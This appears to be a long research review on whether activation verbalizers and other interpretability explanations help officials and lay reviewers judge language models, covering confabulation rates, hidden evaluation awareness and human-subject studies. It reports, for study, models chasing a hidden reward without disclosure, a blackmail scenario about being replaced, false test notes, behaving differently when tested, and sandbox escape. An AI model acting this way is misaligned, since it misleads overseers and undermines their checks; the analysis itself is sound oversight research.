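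They checked this account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, before the tool had run, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92 when the model produced its answer. Two different methods therefore agree on where 491 came from. A board would probably care more about whether the model deceived the user, but the evidence on that is weaker. The graph only concerns numbers, so the conclusion about planning depends on the verbalizer's text and on where its references to deception appeared.

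The researchers tested another description by editing it. When shown a line of code that rewarded even numbers, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number to a user who had asked for an odd one, and it never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number.

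This is good evidence that the altered state affected the answer, though the behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added numbers contain the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers lose points. The original state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit would affect each of these in the same way.

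### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions a test in its reasoning. A drop in that count may not mean that the model is less aware. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Yet when the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of the tests, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5.

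A verbalizer might detect suspicions that don't appear in a model's output. One of Anthropic's tests gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and its reasoning contained nothing about a test. But the verbalizer's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activations. A grading model then looked for descriptions that referred to a test, and one was enough for the transcript to count as aware. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

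Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the measure found awareness of being tested in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, though the model did not mention a test in any of them. The figure was 26 per cent for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1 per cent for real conversations on claude.ai.

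Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure rose and fell when it should:

- **Real use.** It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, and more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.
- **Steering.** The researchers took the difference between the activations for a prompt that announced a test and those for a matched prompt that did not. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
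- **Realism.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a chatty message from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the scale is not calibrated. A reading of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time, and the rule of one description in 50 is arbitrary. Some arithmetic shows how much that rule matters. If each description has the same independent chance q of mentioning a test, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

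1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

The 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified corresponds to a q of about 0.6 per cent. With the same q, reading 10 tokens per transcript would give 6 per cent and reading 200 would give 70 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because descriptions from one transcript are not independent, but they show why an official should not compare such percentages across developers who sample differently.

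The measure can also miss awareness, and in the blackmail test it detected less than the model expressed in writing. The sample was only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions next to the model's written suspicions did not mention them.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but argue that none of the checks shows that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formats would change in the same way. The two flagged coding transcripts support their caution. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the verbalizer had probably picked up the topic.

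For some purposes, the distinction doesn't matter. An official has reason to doubt the test results if a model reacts to anything that sets tests apart from real use. But a report that the model behaved well *because* it knew it was being watched would need much stronger evidence.

Donnelly and colleagues built a test case with a known answer, a version of Qwen3.5-27B that adds a § sign to its reply when it classifies a prompt as a test, though its reasoning rarely mentions this. They tried to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear. Each method's score is how often it would rank a random reply with the sign above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four sets of prompts, the median score was 0.63 for activation oracles, 0.66 for linear probes (weighted sums fitted to detect one property), and 0.72 for a refinement of the logit lens. These scores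 come from the best of many versions of each method, and on one set of prompts none of the three did reliably better than guessing.

The test did not include Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which might do better. But this was an easy case in some respects, because the model relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

### How many of the claims are true

A *confabulation* is a false statement that a verbalizer presents as information from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how common these are by running the Opus 4.6 tool on ordinary text and having a smaller Claude model check each claim against the text. Claims about themes, such as a passage being about Korean history, were true 64 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for named people and other entities and 24 per cent for specific details such as quotations. Many of the false claims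 were related to the text's subject. For the Korean passage, the verbalizer named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

Tools for open models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split descriptions into single claims and compare each with the text up to the activation. The table gives the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or did not support for the tools Anthropic released, reruns of the same method by Lek and colleagues, and their alternative, Flow-NLA.

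| Model under study | Anthropic's release | Rerun | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Some unsupported claims may correctly describe what the model expected to come next, so these figures may overstate the error rate. But many errors are obvious. For example, one description gave three different names for a singer's real name, all wrong, when the text gave it as Di'Jonn Grizzell.

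Another model that read only these same descriptions from Anthropic could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. The descriptions contained enough about the subject and style to identify the right passage, but they also contained a lot of invented detail.

More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat, while in the reruns by Lek and colleagues, confabulation and bad writing increased as the reconstructions improved. Flow-NLA rewards a description for narrowing down the range of possible activations, even when it doesn't improve the single best guess. This lowered the rate of unsupported claims, but most claims were still unsupported.

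### A false start that scored almost as well

If a good reconstruction required true descriptions, training would remove false ones from a verbalizer that started with them. Researchers tested this in 2026 by retraining Anthropic's tool for Qwen2.5-7B after a warm start on statements about each passage that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude wrote, for example, that the craft in an advertisement for a Latin American textile art workshop came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

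The tool with the false start reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, yet 99.3 per cent of its claims were "implausible", the researchers' term for claims that did not fit the text. Only 7.6 per cent of the normal tool's claims fitted the text at the end of training, down from 21 per cent after the warm start.

Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. In another version, every description in the warm start ended with a call to destroy Carthage, and the verbalizer stopped producing this line early in reinforcement learning. A fixed sentence takes up space and gives the reconstructor no information about the activation, while a false statement that changes with the passage can still help, for example by being on roughly the right subject.

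A few true words may also account for most of the score. Even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly. A tool trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which covers those last words, still scored 0.67.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's version, so its rates of false claims may not apply to larger models. Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims than the tool with the false start, but its reconstruction score (FVE) was lower, at 0.61. A reviewer who chose between the two by that score would pick the wrong one.

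### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A description may be true and still contain only information that is already in the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in LatentQA and an older method, Patchscopes, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They use *privileged information* to mean information that a person can get only by looking inside the model. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who trained models to write feature labels.)

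The researchers asked simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. As a control, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the control and LatentQA both got 64 per cent right. With Ministral-8B, the control got 68 per cent right and LatentQA got 61. Patchscopes did much worse with both models. The researchers also trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations. Answers based on the rebuilt text were about as good as LatentQA's on most kinds of question. Correct answers to these questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer reports anything beyond the input.

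Next, Li and colleagues invented people and taught the target model facts about them. When the facts matched what a person's name would suggest, the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts, it was right 3 per cent of the time. When they made up both the names and the facts, it got nothing right. After they taught the verbalizer the made-up facts, it answered correctly, but it did so even when reading a model that had never learned them.

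These results should worry anyone checking a hiring model for bias. Suppose an auditor uses a verbalizer to find out what the model has inferred about where an applicant comes from. The answer could reflect the verbalizer's own associations with the applicant's name, and the auditor could wrongly attribute them to the hiring model.

Li and colleagues tested only small models and did not test natural language autoencoders. Anthropic's verbalizers start as copies of the model under study, so the two encode largely the same knowledge. This should reduce the problem of gaps in knowledge, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the information in a description comes from the model under study or from the verbalizer.

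Denamganaï tested the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for two open models. A language model acting as a monitor had to pick the true account of a conversation from among similar but false ones, such as one that said "copyright" where the conversation was about trademarks. On the scoring scale, 0 was the monitor's performance with mismatched evidence and 100 was perfect choices. When the monitor read the autoencoders' descriptions, it scored 12 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it scored between 92 and 100.

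A reviewer who has the transcript doesn't need a verbalizer to answer such questions. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a verbalizer could reveal that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript can't settle. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little of the information.

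### Reasoning inside a single pass

Verbalizers would be especially valuable if they could reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In another 2026 test, researchers made open models answer about 900 competition maths problems immediately, then read the natural language autoencoders' descriptions of the last activation before each answer.

Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. For both models, about 16 per cent of the descriptions before correct answers contained anything like a chain of reasoning. Each model also gave 78 wrong answers, and before those, only one of Gemma's descriptions and none of Llama's contained anything like one. A reviewer investigating a mistake would therefore almost never have found an explanation.

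Even the good descriptions are hard to trust. One gave the method, an intermediate value and the answer for the slope of a line, but a verbalizer that had recovered the problem could have worked these out itself. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent descriptions from the problem statements alone, and the reconstructor did as well with the best of ten invented descriptions as with the real one. An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B was more misleading. Given the activations for the whole problem, it wrote convincing solutions that reached the correct answer, and it seemed to do so just as often when the model's own answer was badly wrong.

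The models may have done little hidden reasoning, leaving little to find. Better tools for stronger models might find more. But an auditor can't currently treat a fluent account of a model's hidden reasoning as evidence that the reasoning took place.

### From understanding to checking

Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and confirming findings with other methods before fully trusting them. Some evidence supports reading for themes. Claims about themes are more accurate than claims about details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. But both findings cover only claims about the input text, which researchers can check. A theme could also recur because the verbalizer repeats a mistake. For example, it might mistakenly infer a nationality from an applicant's name at every token.

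An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Anthropic's researchers followed this lead to the training data and confirmed it there, finding prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language. An outside reviewer without access to that data would have had only the descriptions.

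A reviewer who would know they needed an expert to interpret 8,192 numbers can understand a sentence immediately, and may not realise that it could be false. Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator will treat such sentences as a model's testimony, or treat their absence as proof of innocence. But a separate model writes the sentences, so they are more like a court interpreter's translation of testimony that nobody else in the room can understand.

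A description of an activation could be accurate and still not explain the model's output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges whether each claim in a description is true of the activation, and states that this does not cover whether the description matches the model's later computation. Few descriptions include such an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues looked at cases where a known change to the prompt altered a model's behaviour, and the verbalizer's text explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of them.

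The phrase "never actually ran it in the session", from Anthropic's safety report, doesn't state a cause either. The verbalizer might have guessed it from other signs in the activation. An official who reads it should ask Anthropic whether anyone has checked if changing the activation also changes the model's false test notes.

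## What people understand when shown a model's internals

Researchers who test explanations on people measure three things. *Felt understanding* is how well people say they understand. *Prediction* is whether they can tell what the model will do when the input changes. *Decision quality* is whether they judge better with the explanation than without it, for example by rejecting more of the model's wrong answers.

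A hiring manager who reads that a model marks down applicants with gaps in their employment may feel that this explains the ratings. A researcher could test whether the manager can predict the model's ratings by showing them two CVs that differ only in a gap and asking which one the model rates lower. To test whether the explanation improves the manager's decisions, the researcher could check whether they overturn more of the model's unfair rejections after reading it. A manager could score high on one of these measures (felt understanding, prediction or decision quality) and low on the other two.

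Felt understanding is the easiest to measure because it takes only a questionnaire, while a test of prediction needs a known right answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested 80 people on reasoning that a model had written. Each person answered 50 questions about which of four earlier steps would, if removed, have changed a later one, and none of the wrong options was designed to trick them. As the title indicates, readers formed mistaken ideas of which steps led to which, a mistake someone could make even if every sentence seemed clear to them.

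### Thirteen philosophy students

Some of the most direct evidence on lay people and model internals comes from the PatchLens paper by Lincroft and colleagues (November 2026). Before designing the PatchLens tool, they held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students worked through a programming tutorial on the logit lens, which shows the words closest to a network's activations at each layer, and then explored a question of their own.

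Nine of the ten students who finished found something potentially interesting. One gave the model a "roses are red" verse to complete and saw near-rhymes that weren't English words, such as "aroo", in the middle layers before a real rhyme appeared. The students had more trouble working out what their findings meant. The one who had seen "steward" rank high before "copilot" was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about models in general. Another produced more graphs than they had time to read.

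Most of the students said they now understood more about how models produce text. Some became more confident that they could explain the process and others became less confident, and those whose confidence fell had been the most confident beforehand. One student, who had studied computer science, said "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues see the drop in confidence as a correction rather than a loss, because the same students were making competent observations. If they are right, feeling that one understands less can be a sign of progress, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to choose between explanations.

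Several students declined to give an opinion when asked about interpretability techniques. Others had run the logit lens themselves but said they trusted it because of their dealings with the experts running the workshop, not because of anything in its output.

### Sixty-one participants and two tools

For the main experiment, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI but were at least moderately interested in how language tools work. After exclusions, 61 remained, 52 of whom used generative AI at least several times a week. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either PatchLens with a guided tutorial or Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive diagram of the parts of a small language model. The typical session lasted just under an hour.

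Everyone then took the same test of 13 questions, with four options each. One question asked what a chatbot is doing when it explains why it gave an answer. The correct answer is that it is producing more text in the usual way, not reading from a record of its internal steps. Finally, participants rated how well they could explain each of the nine topics the test covered.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
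|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 29 |
| Average test score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rating, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Prompts written from scratch | 78 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

Guessing would give an average score of 3.25, so both groups knew a fair amount by the end. Nobody tested them beforehand, so the scores don't show how much they learned from either tool.

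The PatchLens group scored 1.22 questions lower than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. The interval includes both zero and a gap of nearly three questions, so the result does not show either that Transformer Explainer taught more or that the two tools taught equally well. It does make a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely.

The study was simply small for the question. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.78 questions, and an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors:

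2.8 × 0.78 ≈ 2.2 questions

The researchers would have needed (2.2/1.22)² ≈ 3.3 times as many people, or about 200, to detect a gap of 1.22 questions as reliably as a gap of 2.2. The observed gap also depended on which questions and people they counted. For one question, three of the four options, including the right one, used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. Without that question, the gap was 0.91 out of 12. Including six people whom the researchers had excluded, mostly for altering their answers to get into the study, reduced it to 0.54.

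The two groups rated themselves almost the same, though PatchLens users, who scored lower on the test, rated themselves slightly higher. When Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to percentages, PatchLens users had on average rated themselves about 5 points above their test results, and Transformer Explainer users about 10 points below. The comparison is rough, because someone who chooses 3 out of 5 doesn't necessarily expect to get half the answers right.

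Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. But 15 of the 61 people gave themselves the same rating on every topic, and the results don't establish whether people knew which topics they understood. Two of the PatchLens group's three weakest topics were distinguishing confident answers from correct ones and distinguishing answers a model generated from answers it looked up. Any reviewer would need to make both distinctions, and these were among the topics where the group overrated itself most.

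The two groups differed most clearly in the prompts they tried. Both tools accepted any text, but almost every prompt from the Transformer Explainer group just added words to the default sentence. PatchLens users kept the form of the tutorial's questions but supplied their own content. For example, one participant adapted a prompt showing that a model has access only to the text it is given, and wrote "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Lincroft and colleagues suggest that people explore when a tool has shown them how to ask a question, and that letting them type anything isn't enough.

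*Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) makes a stronger argument for this kind of tool. It argues that explanations tend to close a question and leave the reader to accept the system's authority, whereas people come to understand something by working with it directly, as readers once did by writing in the margins of books. Benabdallah proposes letting non-experts follow a word through a model's layers and annotate what happens to it, but has not yet tested the design on users. The PatchLens results partly support the idea. People who could work directly with the model's internals asked many more questions of their own, but there is no sign that they got more answers right.

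PatchLens tested what participants learned about language models. None of them had to audit a model by finding a flaw in it or deciding whether to trust it. A board member could answer all 13 questions correctly and still not know why an agent broke out of its sandbox.

Evidence is mixed on whether learning how models work improves decisions. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, in which a short lesson on ChatGPT's workings and limitations did not reduce how often people adopted its incorrect recommendations, but made them ignore correct ones more often. In a 2026 study by Clerc and colleagues, a two-hour workshop made students more accurate at judging a model's responses.

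### Results that arrive without their limits

Lincroft and colleagues observe that mechanistic results "do not carry their own justification". Each technique supports a limited conclusion, but its output doesn't show where that limit is. When the patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt changes "Rome" to "Paris", the result looks the same whether the patch would work for every landmark or only for this pair. A newcomer has no particular reason to try other pairs, as a researcher would know to do.

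Negative results are even harder to interpret. If the answer stays at "Rome", a newcomer can't tell whether the network also holds the information elsewhere, the prompt was badly chosen or the tool is broken. In a pilot with ten more philosophy students, a bug produced misleading output whenever a prompt ended with a stray space, and two students lost confidence in the tool.

Lincroft and colleagues propose explaining a result's limits in the same place as the result, because people won't read the two together otherwise. They admit that PatchLens only partly does this. Safety reports have the same problem on a larger scale, since a finding may appear in the executive summary and its limits a hundred pages later. A statement that a deception feature stayed inactive, for example, should appear beside the evidence that the feature works.

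### Misreading highlighted words

Most research on how people read explanations concerns an older, simpler kind, which highlights the parts of an input that mattered most to one output. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from customer reviews. The workers believed that a model had judged whether each review was positive, and that a stronger colour behind a word meant the word had been more important. For each sentence, they rated the importance of one word, such as "Don" in "Great Service, Thanks Don", from 1 to 7.

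Workers gave short words lower ratings than longer ones with the same colour, even though the colour gave them the answer directly. Capital letters, a word's position and the emotional tone of the text also affected the ratings, and the ratings drifted as people worked through the sentences. The researchers had assigned the colours at random, which let them separate the effect of the colour from that of the word. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these effects with text from Wikipedia and a different method of scoring words.

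Lincroft and colleagues cite the 2022 experiment by Schuff and colleagues as evidence that people read causes into highlighted text that the model doesn't rely on. The experiment measured perceived importance, so this claim goes slightly beyond it. Still, a lay reader would probably take "important to the model" to mean that the word affected the answer. The readers seem to have relied partly on their own idea of which words ought to matter. If people misread a colour scale for single words, they will probably misread an attribution graph with 55 nodes too, though nobody has established this by experiment.

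Even people with technical training can misread explanations of a model. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues interviewed 6 data scientists, watched 11 at work and surveyed 197 about two widely used interpretability tools. One of them, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. According to a summary by Lincroft and colleagues, practitioners trusted the output too readily and applied it to questions that the methods can't answer.

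### Do explanations improve decisions?

The largest body of evidence on decision quality comes from experiments in which people work with an AI system, with or without an explanation of its output. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results of this kind. That number counts effect sizes and not studies: the results come from 106 experiments in 74 papers, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. An effect size puts different tasks on a common scale. Leaving out a small correction, the one they used is

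g = (average score with AI − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The gain over people working alone averaged 0.62 in the 142 results where people saw an explanation and 0.65 in the 228 where they did not. Telling people how confident the AI was didn't help significantly either. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might do better to focus on other factors.

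An average effect of zero can result from good and bad explanations cancelling out. The analysis also compares different experiments, and those that included explanations may have differed in other ways.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, updates their earlier findings for generative AI. They had AI agents collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). They treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments because they tested many overlapping factors without correcting for the number of tests. An explanation from a chatbot may also help without improving a person's understanding of the chatbot, since it may contain a fact or some working that the person can use directly.

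Explanations may help reviewers score higher than people working alone without helping them catch the AI's mistakes, which is the purpose of review. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a reviewer alone would be right in 70. If a persuasive explanation leads the reviewer to accept every answer, the reviewer's score rises from 70 to 90, but the reviewer catches none of the AI's ten mistakes. The 2026 analysis found the largest gains where the AI alone was better than the person alone, as would be expected if some of the benefit came from people deferring to the AI.

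Knowing the subject may matter more than having an explanation. One set of experiments in the 2024 analysis used the same set-up for two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with an AI, but the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. A hiring manager who knows the job well might therefore catch more of a model's errors than one who has studied the model's features.

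### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists have studied a related problem, in which irrelevant details can make people find an explanation more satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes the first experiment, by Deena Weisberg and colleagues. Participants read about a psychological phenomenon and judged an explanation of it, which was either good or circular. A circular explanation might be that people remember shocking events well because such events are memorable. Half of the explanations also included irrelevant information about the brain, such as that scans show activity in areas involved in memory. People without advanced training preferred the explanations that mentioned the brain.

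Weisberg and her colleagues have repeated and extended the result. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, the irrelevant neuroscience raised lay readers' ratings of bad explanations most, while experts thought it made even the good ones worse. When people compared a good explanation with a bad one, they usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Any reference to the brain was enough to produce the effect, even without technical jargon.

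Other replication attempts have been less successful. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to reproduce a related effect, that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing. Scurich and Shniderman (2014) wrote in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that attempts to replicate the effects of both text and images had largely failed. In their own two experiments, people thought a neuroscience study was sound when its result matched their beliefs and criticised the same study when it did not. There is therefore some doubt that neuroscience is persuasive in general, though the effect of irrelevant neuroscience text has replicated better than that of images.

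Features and circuits may not impress people the way brain areas do, but the parallel is close enough to worry about. A safety report might explain that a model refused a request because its refusal feature was active. If researchers gave the feature that name because it is active when the model refuses, the explanation is circular, but it sounds like a discovery. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* also cites evidence that people like an explanation better when it gives the phenomenon a name, even if the name explains nothing. If Scurich and Shniderman are right, whether a board finds such evidence convincing will depend on whether it already trusts its supplier.

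### Explanations that people could check

Some explanations help lay people find a model's errors. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, recruited 98 native English speakers to check a model that classifies handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Each participant saw 36 images, half of which the model had misclassified. Each image appeared beside three training images of the digit the model had predicted, and the participant judged whether the prediction was correct.

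One group saw the training images that the model treated as most similar to the one in question. These are unhelpful when the model is wrong, because they are often atypical examples that look like the misread image. The other group saw typical images of the digit the model had named, which made mistakes stand out. This second group correctly judged whether the model was right 70 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for the first, and took about 13 seconds per image instead of 16. They were better at doubting the model's wrong answers without becoming more doubtful of its right ones.

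The improvement was modest, and the experiment compared one explanation with another, so it doesn't show how people would have done without any. The second group did not rate their explanations as more helpful or trust the system more, so a survey of how well people felt they understood the system would not have detected the benefit.

These participants didn't need to understand the network or the fairly complicated method that chose the examples. They only had to look at four pictures and judge whether they matched, which takes seconds and no knowledge of Kannada. Few findings about a network's internals are this easy to check. A reviewer can't tell whether a sentence describes a feature accurately by looking at it next to the activation.

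Subject knowledge can also help reviewers check an explanation. In a 2021 experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues include in their first analysis, physical therapists reviewed an AI system's analysis of each patient and corrected the individual factors it used. The system's new assessments were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the AI alone and 75 per cent for the therapists alone. The therapists knew enough about patients to recognise mistakes in the analysis, and their corrections changed the result. Similarly, the medical experts in *Explanations that Transfer* used labels about medicine to predict when features would be active.

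A hiring manager who is told that "the model marked this applicant down for a two-year gap" can check the CV for the gap. This rules out some false explanations, but it can't confirm a true one, because a real gap may have had no effect on the rating.

### Hardly any tests with real reviewers

Very little of this evidence concerns mechanistic findings of the kind a safety report might contain. Lincroft and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that nearly all the research on users dealt with other methods, mainly ones that score the importance of each input. It was still unclear whether non-experts could engage productively with mechanistic explanations. Their own experiment tested teaching, and the medical experts predicted the activity of single features rather than the behaviour of a whole model.

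Researchers who build tools for describing circuits now often use language models to read the descriptions. The system by Arora and colleagues uses a language model to describe a group of features, then scores the description by how well a model can use it to simulate what the group does. This test takes little enough compute to run on every group in a graph, but it can't measure whether an official would understand the description, or would find a false one just as convincing.

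To measure how mechanistic findings affect reviewers' judgment, researchers would have to give real officials or board members cases with known answers, show the findings to only half of the participants, and make some of the findings false. Comparing the two groups would show whether true findings improved verdicts, and the false findings would show how readily participants accepted a mechanism that wasn't there.

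## Whether evidence from inside a model improves a verdict

Researchers have tested whether evidence from inside a model improves judgements about it, using AI systems as the judges instead of officials or board members. A language model answers questions about another model, sometimes with a tool for reading activations and sometimes without one. The difference between its scores is the tool's *uplift*:

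uplift = score with the record and the tool − score with the record alone

The scores with and without the tool must come from the same judge on the same questions, and the researchers must know the right answers. A high score with the tool does not by itself show uplift. If an auditor correctly explains 80 out of 100 incidents with a verbalizer and also explains 80 from the transcripts alone, the verbalizer has provided no uplift.

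Even when an explanation makes people more accurate, the information in it may have little to do with the improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that most influenced an AI system's output raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Perhaps highlights of any kind made people read more carefully.

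### What a signal is worth

Guo and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much a piece of information could help before anyone runs an experiment. They describe a decision by the possible states of the world, the probability of each, the available actions, and a score u(a, s) for taking action a when the true state is s. Their ideal judge knows all the probabilities and always takes the action with the highest expected score. With no information about the case at hand, this judge scores

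R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

After seeing a signal V, which takes the value v in a particular case, the judge scores on average

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v] ]

The value of the signal is R(V) − R(∅).

Suppose 30 out of 100 agents tend to evade monitoring, and a board scores 1 for each agent it classifies correctly. Without a test, its best policy is to call every agent safe, which is right 70 times. A test then flags 24 of the 30 evasive agents and 7 of the 70 safe ones. Most flagged agents are evasive (24 against 7) and most of the others are safe (63 against 6), so the board should follow the test. It will then be right 24 + 63 = 87 times, so the test raises its average score by 0.17 per agent. No human or machine judge with only this test can do better on average.

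A signal can also be informative without improving the verdict. If the test flagged only 6 of the evasive agents and the same 7 safe ones, a flag would raise the probability of evasion from 30 to 46 per cent, but the board would still do best to call every agent safe.

### An ideal judge needs no explanation

Call the model's input X, its output Y and the explanation Z. Guo and colleagues assume that a fixed procedure computes the explanation from the input and output, and they prove that in this case

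R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

They use a general theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, but Bayes' rule is enough to see why. After seeing all three, the judge's belief in a state s is

p(s | x, y, z) = p(s | x, y) · p(z | x, y, s) / p(z | x, y)

Because x and y determine z, this explanation was certain to appear in any state. Both terms for the probability of z therefore equal 1, and the judge's belief stays at p(s | x, y), so the best action and the expected score don't change. By the same reasoning, the model's output adds nothing if the judge already has everything that went into the model.

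So explanations of this kind can help only judges who fall short of the ideal, as all people do. Someone might miss a pattern in the input that is easier to see in the explanation, or might know the odds and still choose badly. Guo and colleagues point out that a judge with no idea how inputs, outputs and outcomes are related has no basis for assessing an explanation. An explanation helps such a judge only if it gives direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is right. An official who hears that a certain feature was active, but doesn't know how often that feature accompanies misconduct, is in a similar position.

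### When the model itself is the unknown

The proof requires the input and output to determine the explanation. They do for a single known model, because the same input produces the same activations. But a reviewer often wants to know what kind of model they are dealing with. Suppose two models both complete the Colosseum prompt with "Rome", but one has a hidden objective. The input and output are identical, but the activations may differ. The probability of a given explanation then depends on which model is being reviewed, so the two terms no longer cancel, and even an ideal judge could learn something from the activations.

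Guo and colleagues' own test of interpretability has this form. They trained one small language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones, then picked one of the two at random to continue each test text. Qwen3-14B, a language model used in place of human judges, received the text, the continuation, and labels it had earlier written for the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder. It then had to decide whether the continuation came from the model trained on toxic comments.

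Showing Qwen3-14B one or two features raised its accuracy by 0.00, three by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04. Guo and colleagues estimate that three features already contained nearly all the information an ideal judge could use, so Qwen3-14B left much of it unused. Their estimate assumes that the input and output determine the explanation, which is doubtful here, but the measured gains do not depend on that assumption.

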